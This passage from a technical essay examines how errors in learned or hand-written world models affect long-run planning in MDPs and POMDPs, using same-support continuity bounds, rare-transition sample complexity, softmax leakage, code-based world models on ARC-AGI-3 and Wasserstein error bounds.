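which is about a quarter of the original bound for small errors and never exceeds 1. The table uses ρ = ε/η.

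| States | η | ε | Chatterjee's bound | Bound from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | above 10^86 | 1.00 |

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the last row allows any error. A small grid world can meet the conditions of the other rows, but few learned world models can. For example, 100 yes-or-no variables give about 10^30 possible states. Keeping even the tighter bound below 0.1 would require relative errors of about 10^−31, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, which is about 10^−16. If the states are continuous, |S| is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

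The error can actually grow with the number of states, so the dependence on that number is not just a weakness of the proof. In an example from Chatterjee, a process moves along positions numbered 0 to 2n, stepping left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. Starting from the middle, it reaches position 0 with probability 1/2. If the model raises the probability of each step towards 0 by ε, this probability rises to about 1/2 + nε for small ε. With ε = 0.001, the exact figure is 0.60 for n = 100 and 0.98 for n = 1,000. The supports match and every transition probability is within 0.001 of the true one, but for n = 1,000 the long-run value is off by 0.48, when the largest possible error is 0.5.

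Rare transitions cause similar trouble, even with very few states. If the damaged door has a 0.1 probability of opening and a 0.1 probability of jamming on each push, a model that overestimates the probability of opening by 0.0005 predicts a long-run value of 0.501 instead of 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.001, the same error changes the predicted value to 0.6. And if the door opens once in a million pushes and jams once in a thousand, a model that gives both events a probability of 0.001 predicts a value of 0.5, when the true value is about 0.001. Anyone relying on the theorem should therefore ask for η as well as evidence that the supports match.

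But counting every state in the exponent often makes the bound too pessimistic. In the Freidlin–Wentzell formula, each state contributes one factor to every product. If the model's probabilities at a state are exactly right, that factor is the same in the model and the world, so it adds nothing to the relative error. A state that the policy never reaches can't affect the policy's value. The exponent therefore only has to count states that a policy under consideration can reach and where the model may be wrong. If a warehouse model has a million states but only ten involve an uncertain outcome, the bound for ten states applies.

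This helps when the uncertainty is confined to a few places, but not when one uncertain quantity, such as how often a wheel slips, affects every state. In the line example, a single wrong number determines all the transition probabilities, but its effect still accumulates with the length of the line.

### How accurate the model must be for its policy to work

A close optimum doesn't guarantee a good policy, so Chatterjee also proves a result about policies. Choose a tolerance τ for the loss, and let

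β = (η/2) × ((1 + τ/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1).

If the supports match and no probability is wrong by more than β, any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal in the model achieves a value in the world within τ of the best possible. The formula uses τ/2 because the loss can be twice the error in the values. The factor of one half in front of η allows for the world's smallest probability being lower than the model's.

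With ten states, η = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, β is about 0.00006. With 1,000 states and η = 0.01, it is about 0.0000001. Within these limits, the reversal in Alur and colleagues' safety example can't happen, because it depends on false transitions.

Few developers could collect enough data to satisfy the ten-state limit. The proof requires only a relative error of at most 0.24%, which is less strict than β for common transitions. To get the standard error that low, a developer would have to try the same action in the same state about 170,000 times if the transition has probability 0.5, and about 3.2 million times if it has probability 0.05. The tighter bound from the odds allows relative errors about four times as large, which would cut these numbers by a factor of about 16, but the developer would still need that many trials for each uncertain state-action pair.

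The policy theorem holds for MDPs and for games where players take turns. If players move at the same time, an optimal policy may not exist, and getting close to the best value can require randomization and unlimited memory. Values are still continuous there when the supports match, but continuity no longer guarantees a simple policy that works in both the model and the world.

### Which mismatches cause a jump

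Chatterjee calls the same-support assumption "necessary". The evidence is the two-state chain with a false exit, so "necessary" here means only that continuity fails for some models with the wrong support.

To tell the cases apart, fix a policy and look at the Markov chain it produces. Some states are transient, which means that the process eventually leaves them for good. The rest belong to closed sets. The process can't leave a closed set once it has entered, and it visits every state in the set infinitely often. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states. Its fundamental matrix is

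(I − Q)^(−1) = I + Q + Q² + …,

and each entry gives the expected number of visits to one transient state when the process starts in another. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this matrix to prove continuity under a constant support, after merging each closed set into a single absorbing state.

If the model has the same closed sets as the world, with the same values, the error in the long-run value is a sum over the transient states. Each term is the expected number of visits to that state in the model times the one-step error there. As in Jamieson's exact formula for discounted rewards, the one-step error is how much the wrong probabilities change the expected true value of the next state.

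Suppose that at each step the damaged door opens with probability 0.05 and jams with probability 0.05, so the true value is 0.5. The model adds a false transition, a window through which the robot reaches the corridor with probability 0.001 per step. In the model, the robot spends an average of 9.9 steps in the room. At each step, the window has a 0.001 chance of replacing a state with value 0.5 by one with value 1, which adds 0.0005 to the error, for a total of about 0.005. Halving the window's probability roughly halves the error. The supports differ and Chatterjee's bound is infinite, but the value still changes continuously because the robot leaves the room soon enough with or without the window.

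If the door is locked and there is no chance of a jam, the example becomes the earlier two-state chain with a false exit. In the world, the room is a closed set, so it has no fundamental matrix. In the model, the expected number of visits is 1/ε and the one-step error is ε, so the total error is 1 for every positive ε.

For a fixed policy, a small false transition can thus cause a jump only if it leads out of a closed set. Even then, the effect depends on the destination and the objective:

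- If the false exit leads to somewhere with the same long-run value, nothing changes.
- If the process leaves for good and the destination has a different value, the value jumps.
- If the process always returns after a short excursion, the average reward changes only slightly, because the excursions are rare. But the goal of visiting a state outside the set infinitely often can go from impossible to certain.

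A false transition between two states of the same closed set does not change the value of a parity objective, because the process already visits both states infinitely often. The false transition does change the average reward, by an amount of order ε.

The agent's choices complicate this, because a transition can be harmless under one policy and lead out of a closed set under another. The relevant sets are called end components. By choosing suitable actions, the agent can stay in an end component forever and get from any state in it to any other. If the model has a false exit from an end component to somewhere better, the planner can repeat the action until the exit occurs, however unlikely it is. A false exit to somewhere worse does less harm if the agent can avoid it. A robot with two equally safe rooms loses nothing if the model wrongly includes a rare accident in one of them, because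 it can stay in the other. The best long-run value drops suddenly only if the model has a false accident everywhere the robot could stay.

Unlike false transitions, missing transitions must disappear once the model is accurate enough. Omitting a transition creates an error at least as large as that transition's true probability, so a model with ε below the smallest positive probability in the world can't be missing any. At realistic levels of accuracy, though, missing transitions can do just as much damage as false ones. If a door opens with probability 0.001 and the model rules this out, the error is only 0.001, but the robot's best long-run value is 0 in the model and 1 in the world.

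An audit can therefore begin with places in the world where the agent could stay forever, such as a locked room, a charging station or a closed loop of web pages. If the model contains a transition out of one of these places, there must be evidence that the transition also exists in the world, even if its probability is tiny. For states that the agent leaves quickly whatever it does, it is usually enough to multiply the expected number of visits by the size of the error.

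### Is the assumption realistic?

Chatterjee argues that in many cases the model and the world do allow the same transitions. A reactive system, such as a controller or a communication protocol, has many state variables. The people analysing it typically know which variables the next step may update in a given state, and have to estimate only the probabilities from observation. Their model then has the right support (the set of transitions with nonzero probability), even though its probabilities are slightly wrong.

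Christ and Yannakakis (2022) take a similar view in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*. They study how long policy iteration, a standard algorithm for solving MDPs, takes when the numbers in the problem change slightly. They keep every zero probability at zero because the application's constraints usually determine which transitions can occur, while the probabilities may well be estimates.

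They also describe what would happen otherwise. Suppose the agent has to reach a target state, and a small change gives every impossible transition a positive probability. Every state can then follow every other, so over an unlimited horizon every policy reaches the target with probability 1. A planner using this model has no reason to prefer pushing the door to standing still.

The argument from known variables is convincing for a model that engineers write by hand from a design. But the theorem needs the exact set of possible next states, and a list of the variables that may change doesn't determine that set. For example, a door's position belongs on the list because a push can change it, but the list doesn't show whether a particular door is locked and will stay shut when pushed.

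Variables can also change together. When a robot's gripper moves while holding a cup, both positions change. A list of the variables that can change includes both positions, but it also permits the gripper to move while the cup stays in mid-air. If ten yes-or-no variables can each flip, the list permits 1,024 next states, but if the variables always flip together, only two of these can occur. A model that predicts each variable separately can give all 1,024 states a positive probability even when it gets each variable's chance of flipping right.

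Engineers often lack even this partial knowledge for a learned world model. Its latent state may have no variables they could recognize, and ordinary training does little to keep the probability of impossible transitions at zero. Chatterjee's argument therefore supports the assumption for hand-written models with known rules, but the assumption has to be justified case by case for learned models.

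### When the agent can't see the state

Everything so far assumes that the agent observes the state. But a robot with a camera sees only part of its surroundings, and a web agent doesn't see the server's database. The standard framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives a signal after each action instead of the state. In a POMDP, matching supports no longer guarantee a continuous long-run value.

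Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2022), in *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives*, prove a weaker result for the average reward per step. They show that for any tolerance, some finite-memory policy comes within that tolerance of the best value, and that the long-run reward of any such policy is robust to small changes in the probabilities. It follows that the best value is lower semicontinuous, which means that a small enough change to a given POMDP can't lower its best value by much, though it may raise it by a lot.

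This result allows only small relative changes to the probabilities. For each hidden state and action, the authors compare the probability of every combination of next state and signal in the two POMDPs. The distance is the largest ratio minus 1. It is finite only if both POMDPs allow the same combinations, so the possible signals have to match as well as the possible next states. The value is also continuous in the rewards and in the agent's starting beliefs, so changes to those need no such restriction.

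*Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) gives an example in which the value jumps although the support stays the same. A hidden state is either "up" or "down", with equal probability, and never changes. At each step, the agent can guess "up", guess "down" or wait. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, but the agent doesn't see the reward. Waiting earns 0 and produces one of two signals. If both signals have probability 1/2 in both states, they carry no information, and the best average reward is 1/2.

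Now change the signal probabilities in the "down" state to 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. An agent with unlimited time can wait, count the signals until it is nearly sure of the state, and then guess correctly forever. The best average reward is therefore 1 for any positive ε. Both signals are possible before and after the change, and with ε = 0.001, the relative error in their probabilities is only about 0.2%.

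If the signals carry no information in the world but the model has ε = 0.001, the planner expects an average reward of 1. Under the model, it would need to wait for about 2.7 million signals to be right 95% of the time. In the world, its choice after waiting is still a guess, so it gets 1/2 on average. No policy can do better in this problem, so the policy is still good even though the model's estimate is badly wrong. But if there is also a safe option that gives 0.7 at every step, the planner rejects it and loses 0.2 per step. If instead the signals are informative in the world but not in the model, the planner does not wait for them, and gets 1/2 when it could have gotten 1.

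Discounting removes most of the problem here too. An agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps gains almost nothing by waiting for millions of signals, so a tiny difference between the signals hardly affects its value.

Auditors can calculate how robust a finite-memory policy is to model error. Saona Urmeneta shows that when an agent uses such a policy in a slightly different POMDP, its average reward falls by at most 4 × K × S × M × d, where K is the number of hidden states, S the number of signals, M the number of memory states in the policy and d the relative distance between the two POMDPs. With two hidden states, two signals and ten memory states, a relative error of 0.0003 can lower the average reward by at most about 0.05. But a policy that counts 2.7 million signals needs at least that many memory states. At a relative error of 0.002, the bound is then about 86,000, which is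 too large to guarantee anything.

It's also impossible to choose a safe level of accuracy before planning. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that no general rule can bound the necessary memory from the POMDP's description, because such a bound would solve a problem known to be undecidable. An auditor can apply the formula to a particular policy once the planner produces it, but can't promise in advance that a near-optimal policy will have a small enough memory.

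If the support changes as well, even the one-sided guarantee can fail. *Strategies in POMDPs with Stage Duration* (2026) studies how the long-run value depends on the length h of a time step, where h = 1 is a full step and a shorter step leaves the state unchanged with probability at least 1 − h. If the agent sees the state, the long-run value is the same for every h, because shorter steps only slow the process down. With hidden states, the paper applies the lower semicontinuity result for 0 < h < 1, where small changes in h do not change the support. At h = 1, where the extra chance of staying in the same state disappears, lower semicontinuity can fail, even for an agent that receives no information about the state.

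Suppose a light alternates between red and green at every step, and an agent that can't see it has to name its colour. If the agent knows the first colour, it can always be right by alternating its answers. But if the light has a 0.001 chance of failing to switch at each step, the agent's chance of being right falls to 75% after about 350 steps, and its long-run average accuracy falls to 1/2. Any chance of failure, however small, leads to the same average. An agent that could see the light would lose nothing, because both colours already recur forever. For an agent that relies on its memory, a false transition inside a closed set can therefore be as damaging as a false exit.

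## Find out which transitions are possible, from data and from known rules

By default, a learned model rarely has the right support, which is the set of transitions it gives nonzero probability. Standard output layers always give impossible transitions some probability, and the standard training objective barely penalizes this when the probability is small. Data can show that a transition is possible, but ruling one out requires knowledge from outside the data.

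### Why training leaves false transitions in the model

Let P be the true distribution over next states for some state and action, and P̂ the model's distribution. With enough data, maximum likelihood training amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the world to the model,

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ P(s) ln(P(s) / P̂(s)),

where the sum runs over the next states s that can occur in the world. Impossible states have no term in this sum. They matter only because they take probability away from real outcomes. If the model gives them a total of ε and divides the rest in the right proportions, every ratio in the sum is 1/(1−ε), so the divergence is −ln(1−ε). For ε = 0.001 that is about 0.001, yet the same ε is enough to make a planner with γ = 0.999 value a locked door at half the maximum. Ruling out something that does happen makes the divergence infinite, so a developer who isn't sure whether an event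 can occur has a good reason to keep its probability above zero.

The divergence also depends very little on the probability a model assigns to a rare event. If an event's true probability is one in a million, a model that puts it at one in a thousand has a divergence of about 0.001, and a model that puts it at one in a billion has a divergence of about 0.000006. Training noise can easily hide differences this small.

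Longer training lowers the probability of an impossible transition more and more slowly. Most models with discrete outputs use a softmax, which converts each outcome's score z into a probability proportional to e^z, so no finite score makes an outcome impossible. Suppose an agent is in a room behind a locked door, and the model has two outputs, room and corridor. Each step of plain gradient descent lowers the corridor's score by an amount proportional to its current probability ε and raises the room's score equally. The steps therefore shrink along with ε, and ε ends up inversely proportional to the number of steps. Reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0005 takes about as many further steps as all the training before.

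Some developers deliberately give impossible outcomes some probability. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as a representative latent world model. Its latent state is a set of categorical variables, each with its own softmax. Earlier versions had sudden spikes in the KL loss, so the team made every predicted distribution a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. This keeps every category's probability above zero, however long the model trains.

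Suppose there are 32 such variables with 32 categories each. Even if the network's output puts all the probability for each variable on one category, each variable has a 0.97% chance of landing in a different category, and at least one does so in about 27% of steps. The loss function can allow even more probability on other states. It compares the predicted distribution with the one the encoder computes from the actual next observation, and it ignores the difference once the KL divergence falls below 1. If the encoder put all its probability on one next latent state, the predictor could give other states up to 63% of the probability (1 − 1/e) without a penalty from this term.

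Such a model allows every latent state to follow every other, so it can't have the same support as a world with any restrictions, and Chatterjee's long-run theorem doesn't cover it. The discounted bounds do, but they are too loose to be useful here. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, and with 27% of the probability misplaced, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a scaled value error of 0.99. DreamerV3 nevertheless performs well on more than 150 tasks, so its actual errors must usually be much smaller. One likely reason is that the uniform share is spread equally over all categories, so it doesn't favour rewarding ones. Another is that Hafner and colleagues apply the same 1% mixture to the encoder, so the networks that predict rewards and reconstruct observations train on slightly noisy states and can learn to ignore the noise.

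Deleting every probability below some cutoff after training fails because it also removes rare transitions that are real. A model that counts outcomes has a similar problem. If it gives unseen outcomes zero probability, it has no false transitions as long as the records are accurate, but it misses every possible transition that hasn't happened yet. The standard remedy, adding one to every count, can create false transitions. After 10,000 failed pushes against a locked door, the model still gives reaching the corridor a probability of 1 in 10,002, so a robot with a long-run goal keeps pushing.

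### What a sample can rule out

A single observation proves that a transition is possible, unless a sensor failed. If a transition has probability p, then n independent tries all miss it with probability (1−p)^n. Seeing it at least once with confidence 1−δ therefore takes

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p)

tries of the same action in the same state. With p = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, n is 688. With p = 10^−6, it is about 6.9 million.

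The same calculation gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that hasn't occurred. After 10,000 tries without it, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.0003 (roughly 3/n for n tries). But an event with probability 0.0003 per step has a 95% chance of happening at least once in the next 10,000 steps, so a test without incidents gives almost no assurance about a deployment of the same length. To be 95% confident that the chance of an incident during deployment is below 5%, the developer needs a test about 58 times as long as the deployment. That is 584,000 tries for an agent that runs for 10,000 steps, and no test is long enough for an agent that runs without limit.

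Bayesian statistics can assign a probability to the hypothesis that the door is locked, but the answer depends on the alternative. Suppose the odds start even. If the alternative is that every probability of opening is equally likely, 10,000 failed pushes raise the odds of a locked door to about 10,000 to 1. If the alternative is a door that opens once in a million pushes, the odds rise only to 1.01 to 1. Someone has to decide how small a nonzero probability of opening could be, and 10,000 pushes provide very little information about that.

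These figures also assume that the tries are independent and cover the conditions of deployment. Pushing a door 10,000 times in summer doesn't test how it behaves in winter. The figures also apply to only one state and one action. Suppose a model has 1,000 state-action pairs, each of which might have an unseen exit that occurs with probability 0.01 per try. Ruling out such exits for all the pairs with 99.9% confidence takes 1,375 tries per pair, or about 1.4 million in total. A robot with a camera may never be in exactly the same state twice, so its model has to generalize from similar states, and this arithmetic no longer gives a guarantee.

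Recorded data is also incomplete because it reflects the choices of whoever was in control. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose next latent state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. Its results depend on how much the recorded actions vary when the state is the same. If the actions have a variance of 0.01 in some direction and the model has the wrong effect for that direction, the squared error for an action one unit away can be 100 times the mistake's contribution to the training loss. If the variance is zero, the data doesn't determine the effect at all. For example, if a robot has always braked near stairs, its records don't show what happens when it doesn't brake, but a planner may still choose not to.

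### Why long-run goals can't be learned from samples alone

Yang and colleagues' theorem, which limits finite-sample guarantees to goals with a finite horizon, rests on the same arithmetic. Yang and colleagues use a pair of environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. In robot terms, a room has two doors, one to the corridor and one to a pit, and each opens with probability p when the robot pushes it. Until one of them opens, the robot can only guess which is which. It sees neither open in N pushes with probability (1−p)^N, and then guesses wrong half the time. Keeping the risk of a wrong choice below δ therefore takes at least

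N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p)

pushes. With δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p = 10^−6. Since p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is large enough. The proof even lets the learner test any action in any state without having to travel there, so a perfect simulator that only returns samples wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this problem with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples required for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

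Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for safety goals. A robot can stay in its room forever or move to a second room and stay there. In one possible world, the first room is safe and the second has a small probability q of a fatal accident at each step. In another, the risks are reversed. Over unlimited time, any policy that is likely to survive in one of these worlds is likely to die in the other. The probability that K samples contain no accident is at least (1−q)^K, which is close to 1 if q is small enough, so the robot probably can't tell from the samples which room is safe. The same kind of proof covers average reward and the goal of eventually reaching a target.

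Checking a finished policy is no easier than learning one. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can certify that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The certificate is a function that assigns every state a rank of at least 0. Outside the target, the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed positive amount at every step. Since the expected rank can't fall below 0, the process must reach the target with probability 1. One such function is the expected number of steps left to reach the target.

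If the transition probabilities are known, verifying a certificate is simple arithmetic. Akshay and colleagues prove that with samples alone, no algorithm can reliably produce a correct certificate or verify a proposed one within a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired confidence. In their example, the process can reach the target only through an exit that has probability ε. Until the exit occurs, the data look the same as data from a process that can never exit. Seeing the exit with probability at least 1−δ takes at least ln δ / ln(1−ε) samples, which is again 688 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

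### What a known minimum probability adds

All of these proofs need probabilities that can be arbitrarily small, so they fail if someone knows a positive number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. With p_min = 0.01, if a transition doesn't occur in 688 tries, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that it is impossible and set its probability to zero. After enough tries everywhere, the model will have the same support as the world. With the support and p_min known, Chatterjee's bound applies.

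Methods based on this idea have become practical for small systems. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm for reaching a target with no time limit that needs either p_min or the graph of possible transitions. According to Ashok and colleagues, earlier methods with guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states, while theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. If computing time runs out first, the algorithm reports the accuracy it has reached. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported error can then be as large as 1, which provides no guarantee.

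A known p_min also makes certificates learnable, but learning them may take a very large number of samples. The number that Akshay and colleagues require grows exponentially with the number of steps on the shortest route to the target from the farthest state. With p_min = 0.1 and five such steps, the absolute errors of all transition probabilities in the model must add up to less than about 6 × 10^−8. It is an open question whether the exponential growth can be avoided.

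In practice, a model may need much less accuracy than the general condition in Akshay and colleagues requires. Under that condition, the model's total error multiplied by the largest expected number of steps to the target must be below 1. They computed certificates for seven test problems and then changed the transition probabilities. The condition held in only four problems, but all seven certificates remained valid. In a problem with 100 states, a single rare transition raised the largest expected time to about 10,700 steps and the product to about 107, but the expected rank still fell by at least 0.958 per step, compared with 1 in the model.

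But the condition correctly rejects the locked door. A model that assigns probability ε to a false exit predicts an average of 1/ε steps to the corridor. Its total error is 2ε, because ε is missing from one outcome and added to another. The product of these two numbers is 2 however small ε is, so the certificate can pass only if the false exit is removed.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) repeats an argument that knowing the minimum transition probability, p_min, is a relatively light assumption in many settings, especially compared with knowing the whole transition graph. The argument is convincing when people designed the randomness, as with dice, shuffled cards or a communication protocol that waits for a random time. It is much less convincing for physical machines, since nobody knows the smallest probability with which a gripper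 can drop a cup. If the chosen p_min is too high, the model omits real but rare transitions.

Combining variables also makes p_min much smaller. A single die has a p_min of 1/6, but ten dice read in a fixed order have a p_min of about 1 in 60 million. Testing each die separately avoids this problem, but only if the dice are independent.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces knowledge of p_min with a series of guesses. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2^k, and it sets the tolerated error and the tolerated risk of failure to 1/2^k as well. The assumption is true from some stage on. Because the risks of failure add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy that the algorithm produces is optimal.

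Nobody can tell when this stage has come, because it depends on the true p_min and on the difference in value between the best policies and the next best. The algorithm assumes a p_min of about one in a thousand at stage 10 and about one in a million at stage 20, but it cannot detect whether its assumption is still too high. The result is therefore of little use to someone who has to decide by a certain date whether an agent is ready.

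### Rare disasters

Missing transitions are most dangerous when they lead to large losses. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The main aisle gives a reward of 9. A shortcut gives 10, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, which carries a penalty of 50,000. Collisions lower the shortcut's average reward by 5, to 5, so the main aisle is better. The developer estimates the collision rate by counting collisions in records of 5,000 trips through the shortcut.

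| Collisions in the records | Chance of such records | Estimated collision rate | Estimated earnings per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0004 | −10 |

None of these estimates is close to 5. In the most likely case, the records contain no collision, so the robot takes the shortcut every time and loses an average of 4 per trip compared with the main aisle.

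This mistake looks negligible by the usual measures of accuracy. The collision-free model has a total variation error of only 0.0001, and its value error is also about 0.0001 of the range between the worst and best outcomes, which is about 50,000. But the true difference in value between the two routes is even smaller, at 0.00008 of that range. When one outcome is catastrophic, an error that is small relative to the full range can still reverse the decision, so auditors should compare the possible value error with the differences in value between the agent's options.

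More data would help, but the robot would need a lot. The shortcut is worth taking only if the collision rate is below 1 in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 trips without a collision. At the true rate, that many trips would cause about 15 collisions and cost about 750,000.

A softmax model can make the opposite mistake. DreamerV3, for example, mixes a 1% uniform share into its distributions over 32 categories. If one of those categories is a collision, its probability is at least 0.0003, so the expected loss is about 16 per trip. A planner using this model will avoid the shortcut even if the shortcut is perfectly safe.

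Developers of driving models face the same counting problem. Realistic crashes in a model's output don't show that the model generates crashes at the right rate. Measuring a crash rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 crashes. If crashes occur once per 10,000 trips, that requires nearly a million recorded trips. The model can easily generate that many, but developers also need records of real trips to compare the rates.

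### Adding known rules

Rules can justify giving a transition a probability of exactly zero, which data can't. For example, a chess bishop never moves to a square of the other colour, and a robot doesn't pass through a solid wall. Zidan and colleagues list physics-informed models, which incorporate this kind of knowledge, among the main families of world models. In a model with a softmax output, the simplest method is to mask forbidden outcomes by setting their scores to minus infinity. The softmax then gives them zero probability and divides all the probability among the other outcomes.

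A transition is known to be possible if it appears in the data, and known to be impossible if a correct rule forbids it. All other transitions are undetermined. Suppose a robot has pushed a door several times. Its records may show that the door can open or stick, and the building plan may rule out the robot ending up on another floor, but neither settles whether the door can jam permanently. The same-support assumption is well founded only when there are no undetermined transitions left.

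Few real systems will get that far. The undetermined transitions that matter most are again those out of places where the agent could stay forever. The auditor can solve the model with and without each of these transitions. If the planner's choice and its value barely change, the auditor can leave that transition undetermined.

If a rule wrongly forbids a transition, further training can't restore it, because the mask overrides whatever the network learns. But this mistake is easier to detect than an ordinary modelling error, because the log loss becomes infinite the first time the forbidden transition occurs. A softmax without a mask gives the same transition some small probability, so the developer may see only a slightly worse average loss.

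The answers to some long-run questions depend only on the graph of possible transitions. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this graph determines the states from which an agent can achieve a parity objective with probability 1, and that fast algorithms can find those states. Where success is possible but not certain, as with the door that can either open or jam, the value also depends on the transition probabilities, so the developer needs data again. Alur and colleagues cite an algorithm by Fu and Topcu that learns to achieve temporal-logic goals with finite-sample guarantees when the graph is known. According to Yang and colleagues, its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state, which is generally unknown.

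### World models written as code

AI agents can now write down the rules themselves. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games in which players must discover the controls and the goal. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Python program with two functions. One takes a 64 × 64 grid and an action and returns the next grid, and the other recognizes when a level is complete.

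The surrounding software blocks every scored move until the program reproduces all the transitions recorded so far. A planner then uses the program to search for a short route to the goal, and the agent follows it one move at a time. If the real game differs from the prediction, the agent stops, adds the failed prediction as a new test case, and repairs the program.

Twin scored 93.3 out of 100 on the 25 public games and cleared 179 of their 183 levels. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people new to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 when it played directly and 61.1 in an ordinary coding harness, where it cleared 148 levels. That harness lacked the program, the replay check and the search, so the result doesn't show how much each of them contributes. A system can also score high without an explicit model of the game. Prime Agent, which lets the agent modify its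 own tools and memory, scored 78.3 with the same base model and 95.5 with Claude Opus 5.

A program like this predicts a single next state, so it can't give impossible transitions a small probability, and a planner using it won't wait for an exit that opens once in a thousand steps. But when the program is wrong, it gives the wrong state probability one, so a single faulty line of code can create a seemingly reliable route that doesn't exist in the game.

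Reproducing every recorded transition doesn't rule this out. Skoutnev and colleagues tested the final programs on actions that the agent had never tried in states it had visited. In 20,790 such tests, the programs predicted the exact next grid 70.1% of the time, with results for individual games ranging from 9.9% to 98.8%. In wa30, the game with the lowest figure, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but was wrong on 90% of the untried actions. One failure in 713 fresh, independent tests would put the error rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply here because the agent had written and repaired the program to fit the recorded transitions.

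The errors also affected planning. On 174 levels, Skoutnev and colleagues went back to a point six moves before the agent's win and ran the same search in the program and in the real game engine. On 102 levels, both searches found a route to a win. On 57, only the search in the engine found one. On five, only the search in the program did, and all five of its routes failed in the real game. Neither search found a route on the remaining ten.

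Twin scored well despite these errors because it checked every move. About 20% of its moves turned out differently than the program predicted, and each mismatch led to a repair. This works in a grid game, where a wrong move does little harm, but a robot near a staircase could fall the first time a prediction is wrong.

Twin's replay check also assumes that the game is deterministic. If an action has a side effect one time in a thousand, the program omits that effect until it happens. After that, the records may contain two different results for the same grid and action, and no deterministic program that sees only the current grid can reproduce both. Skoutnev and colleagues leave probabilistic programs to future work.

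People can read code, so an auditor can find the branches that have not run on any recorded transition. The auditor can then require a test before the agent follows a plan that depends on one of those branches.

Some wrong predictions may do no harm. In the game cd82, the program got 43.3% of the untried cases wrong, but 90% of the discrepancies were in 11 of the 4,096 cells, all in a progress bar along the bottom edge. Total variation distance is 1 for each of these mistakes, as it would be if the program had put the player on the wrong side of a wall.

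## Measure the error of a model that predicts a single next state

Total variation distance treats every wrong prediction as a complete error. Suppose a robot's step always ends at 1.00 metres and its model predicts 1.01. The model predicts a transition that never happens and misses the one that does, so the total variation distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the model had predicted 50 metres.

With an error of ε = 1, Lobel and Parr's discounted bound equals γ, so at γ = 0.9 it allows a value error of 90% of the possible range. Chatterjee's long-run theorem doesn't apply, because the supports differ. Better training doesn't help until the predictions are exactly right, because in a deterministic system the total variation distance stays at its maximum for any nonzero error, as Kara and Yüksel (2018) point out in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*.

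The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two single points, this is the distance between them, here 0.01 metres. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares this with the KL divergence and total variation distance on a process that randomly adds or subtracts a constant, using a model whose constant is slightly wrong. The two distributions share no possible next states, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two constants.

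### A bound based on distance

A small displacement matters little if nearby states have similar values. Let K be the largest rate at which the true optimal value changes with the state, so two states a distance d apart differ in value by at most Kd. Let W be the largest Wasserstein error over all states and actions, and let D be the largest gap between a state's optimal value in the model and in the world.

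The derivation is the same as for the simulation lemma, except that a wrong next-state distribution now changes the value by at most KW instead of ε. This gives D ≤ γ(KW + D), and therefore

D ≤ γKW / (1 − γ).

*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) proves this bound when rewards are bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact. The distribution of next states must also vary continuously with the state and action, in both the model and the world.

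K is finite if the rewards and the dynamics are smooth enough. Let L_R be the largest rate at which the reward changes with the state, and L_T the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. Two states that start a distance d apart are then at most L_T^t × d apart after t steps. Summing the discounted reward differences gives K ≤ L_R/(1 − γL_T), provided that γL_T is below 1. At γ = 0.9, this bound holds only if each step stretches distances by less than about 11%.

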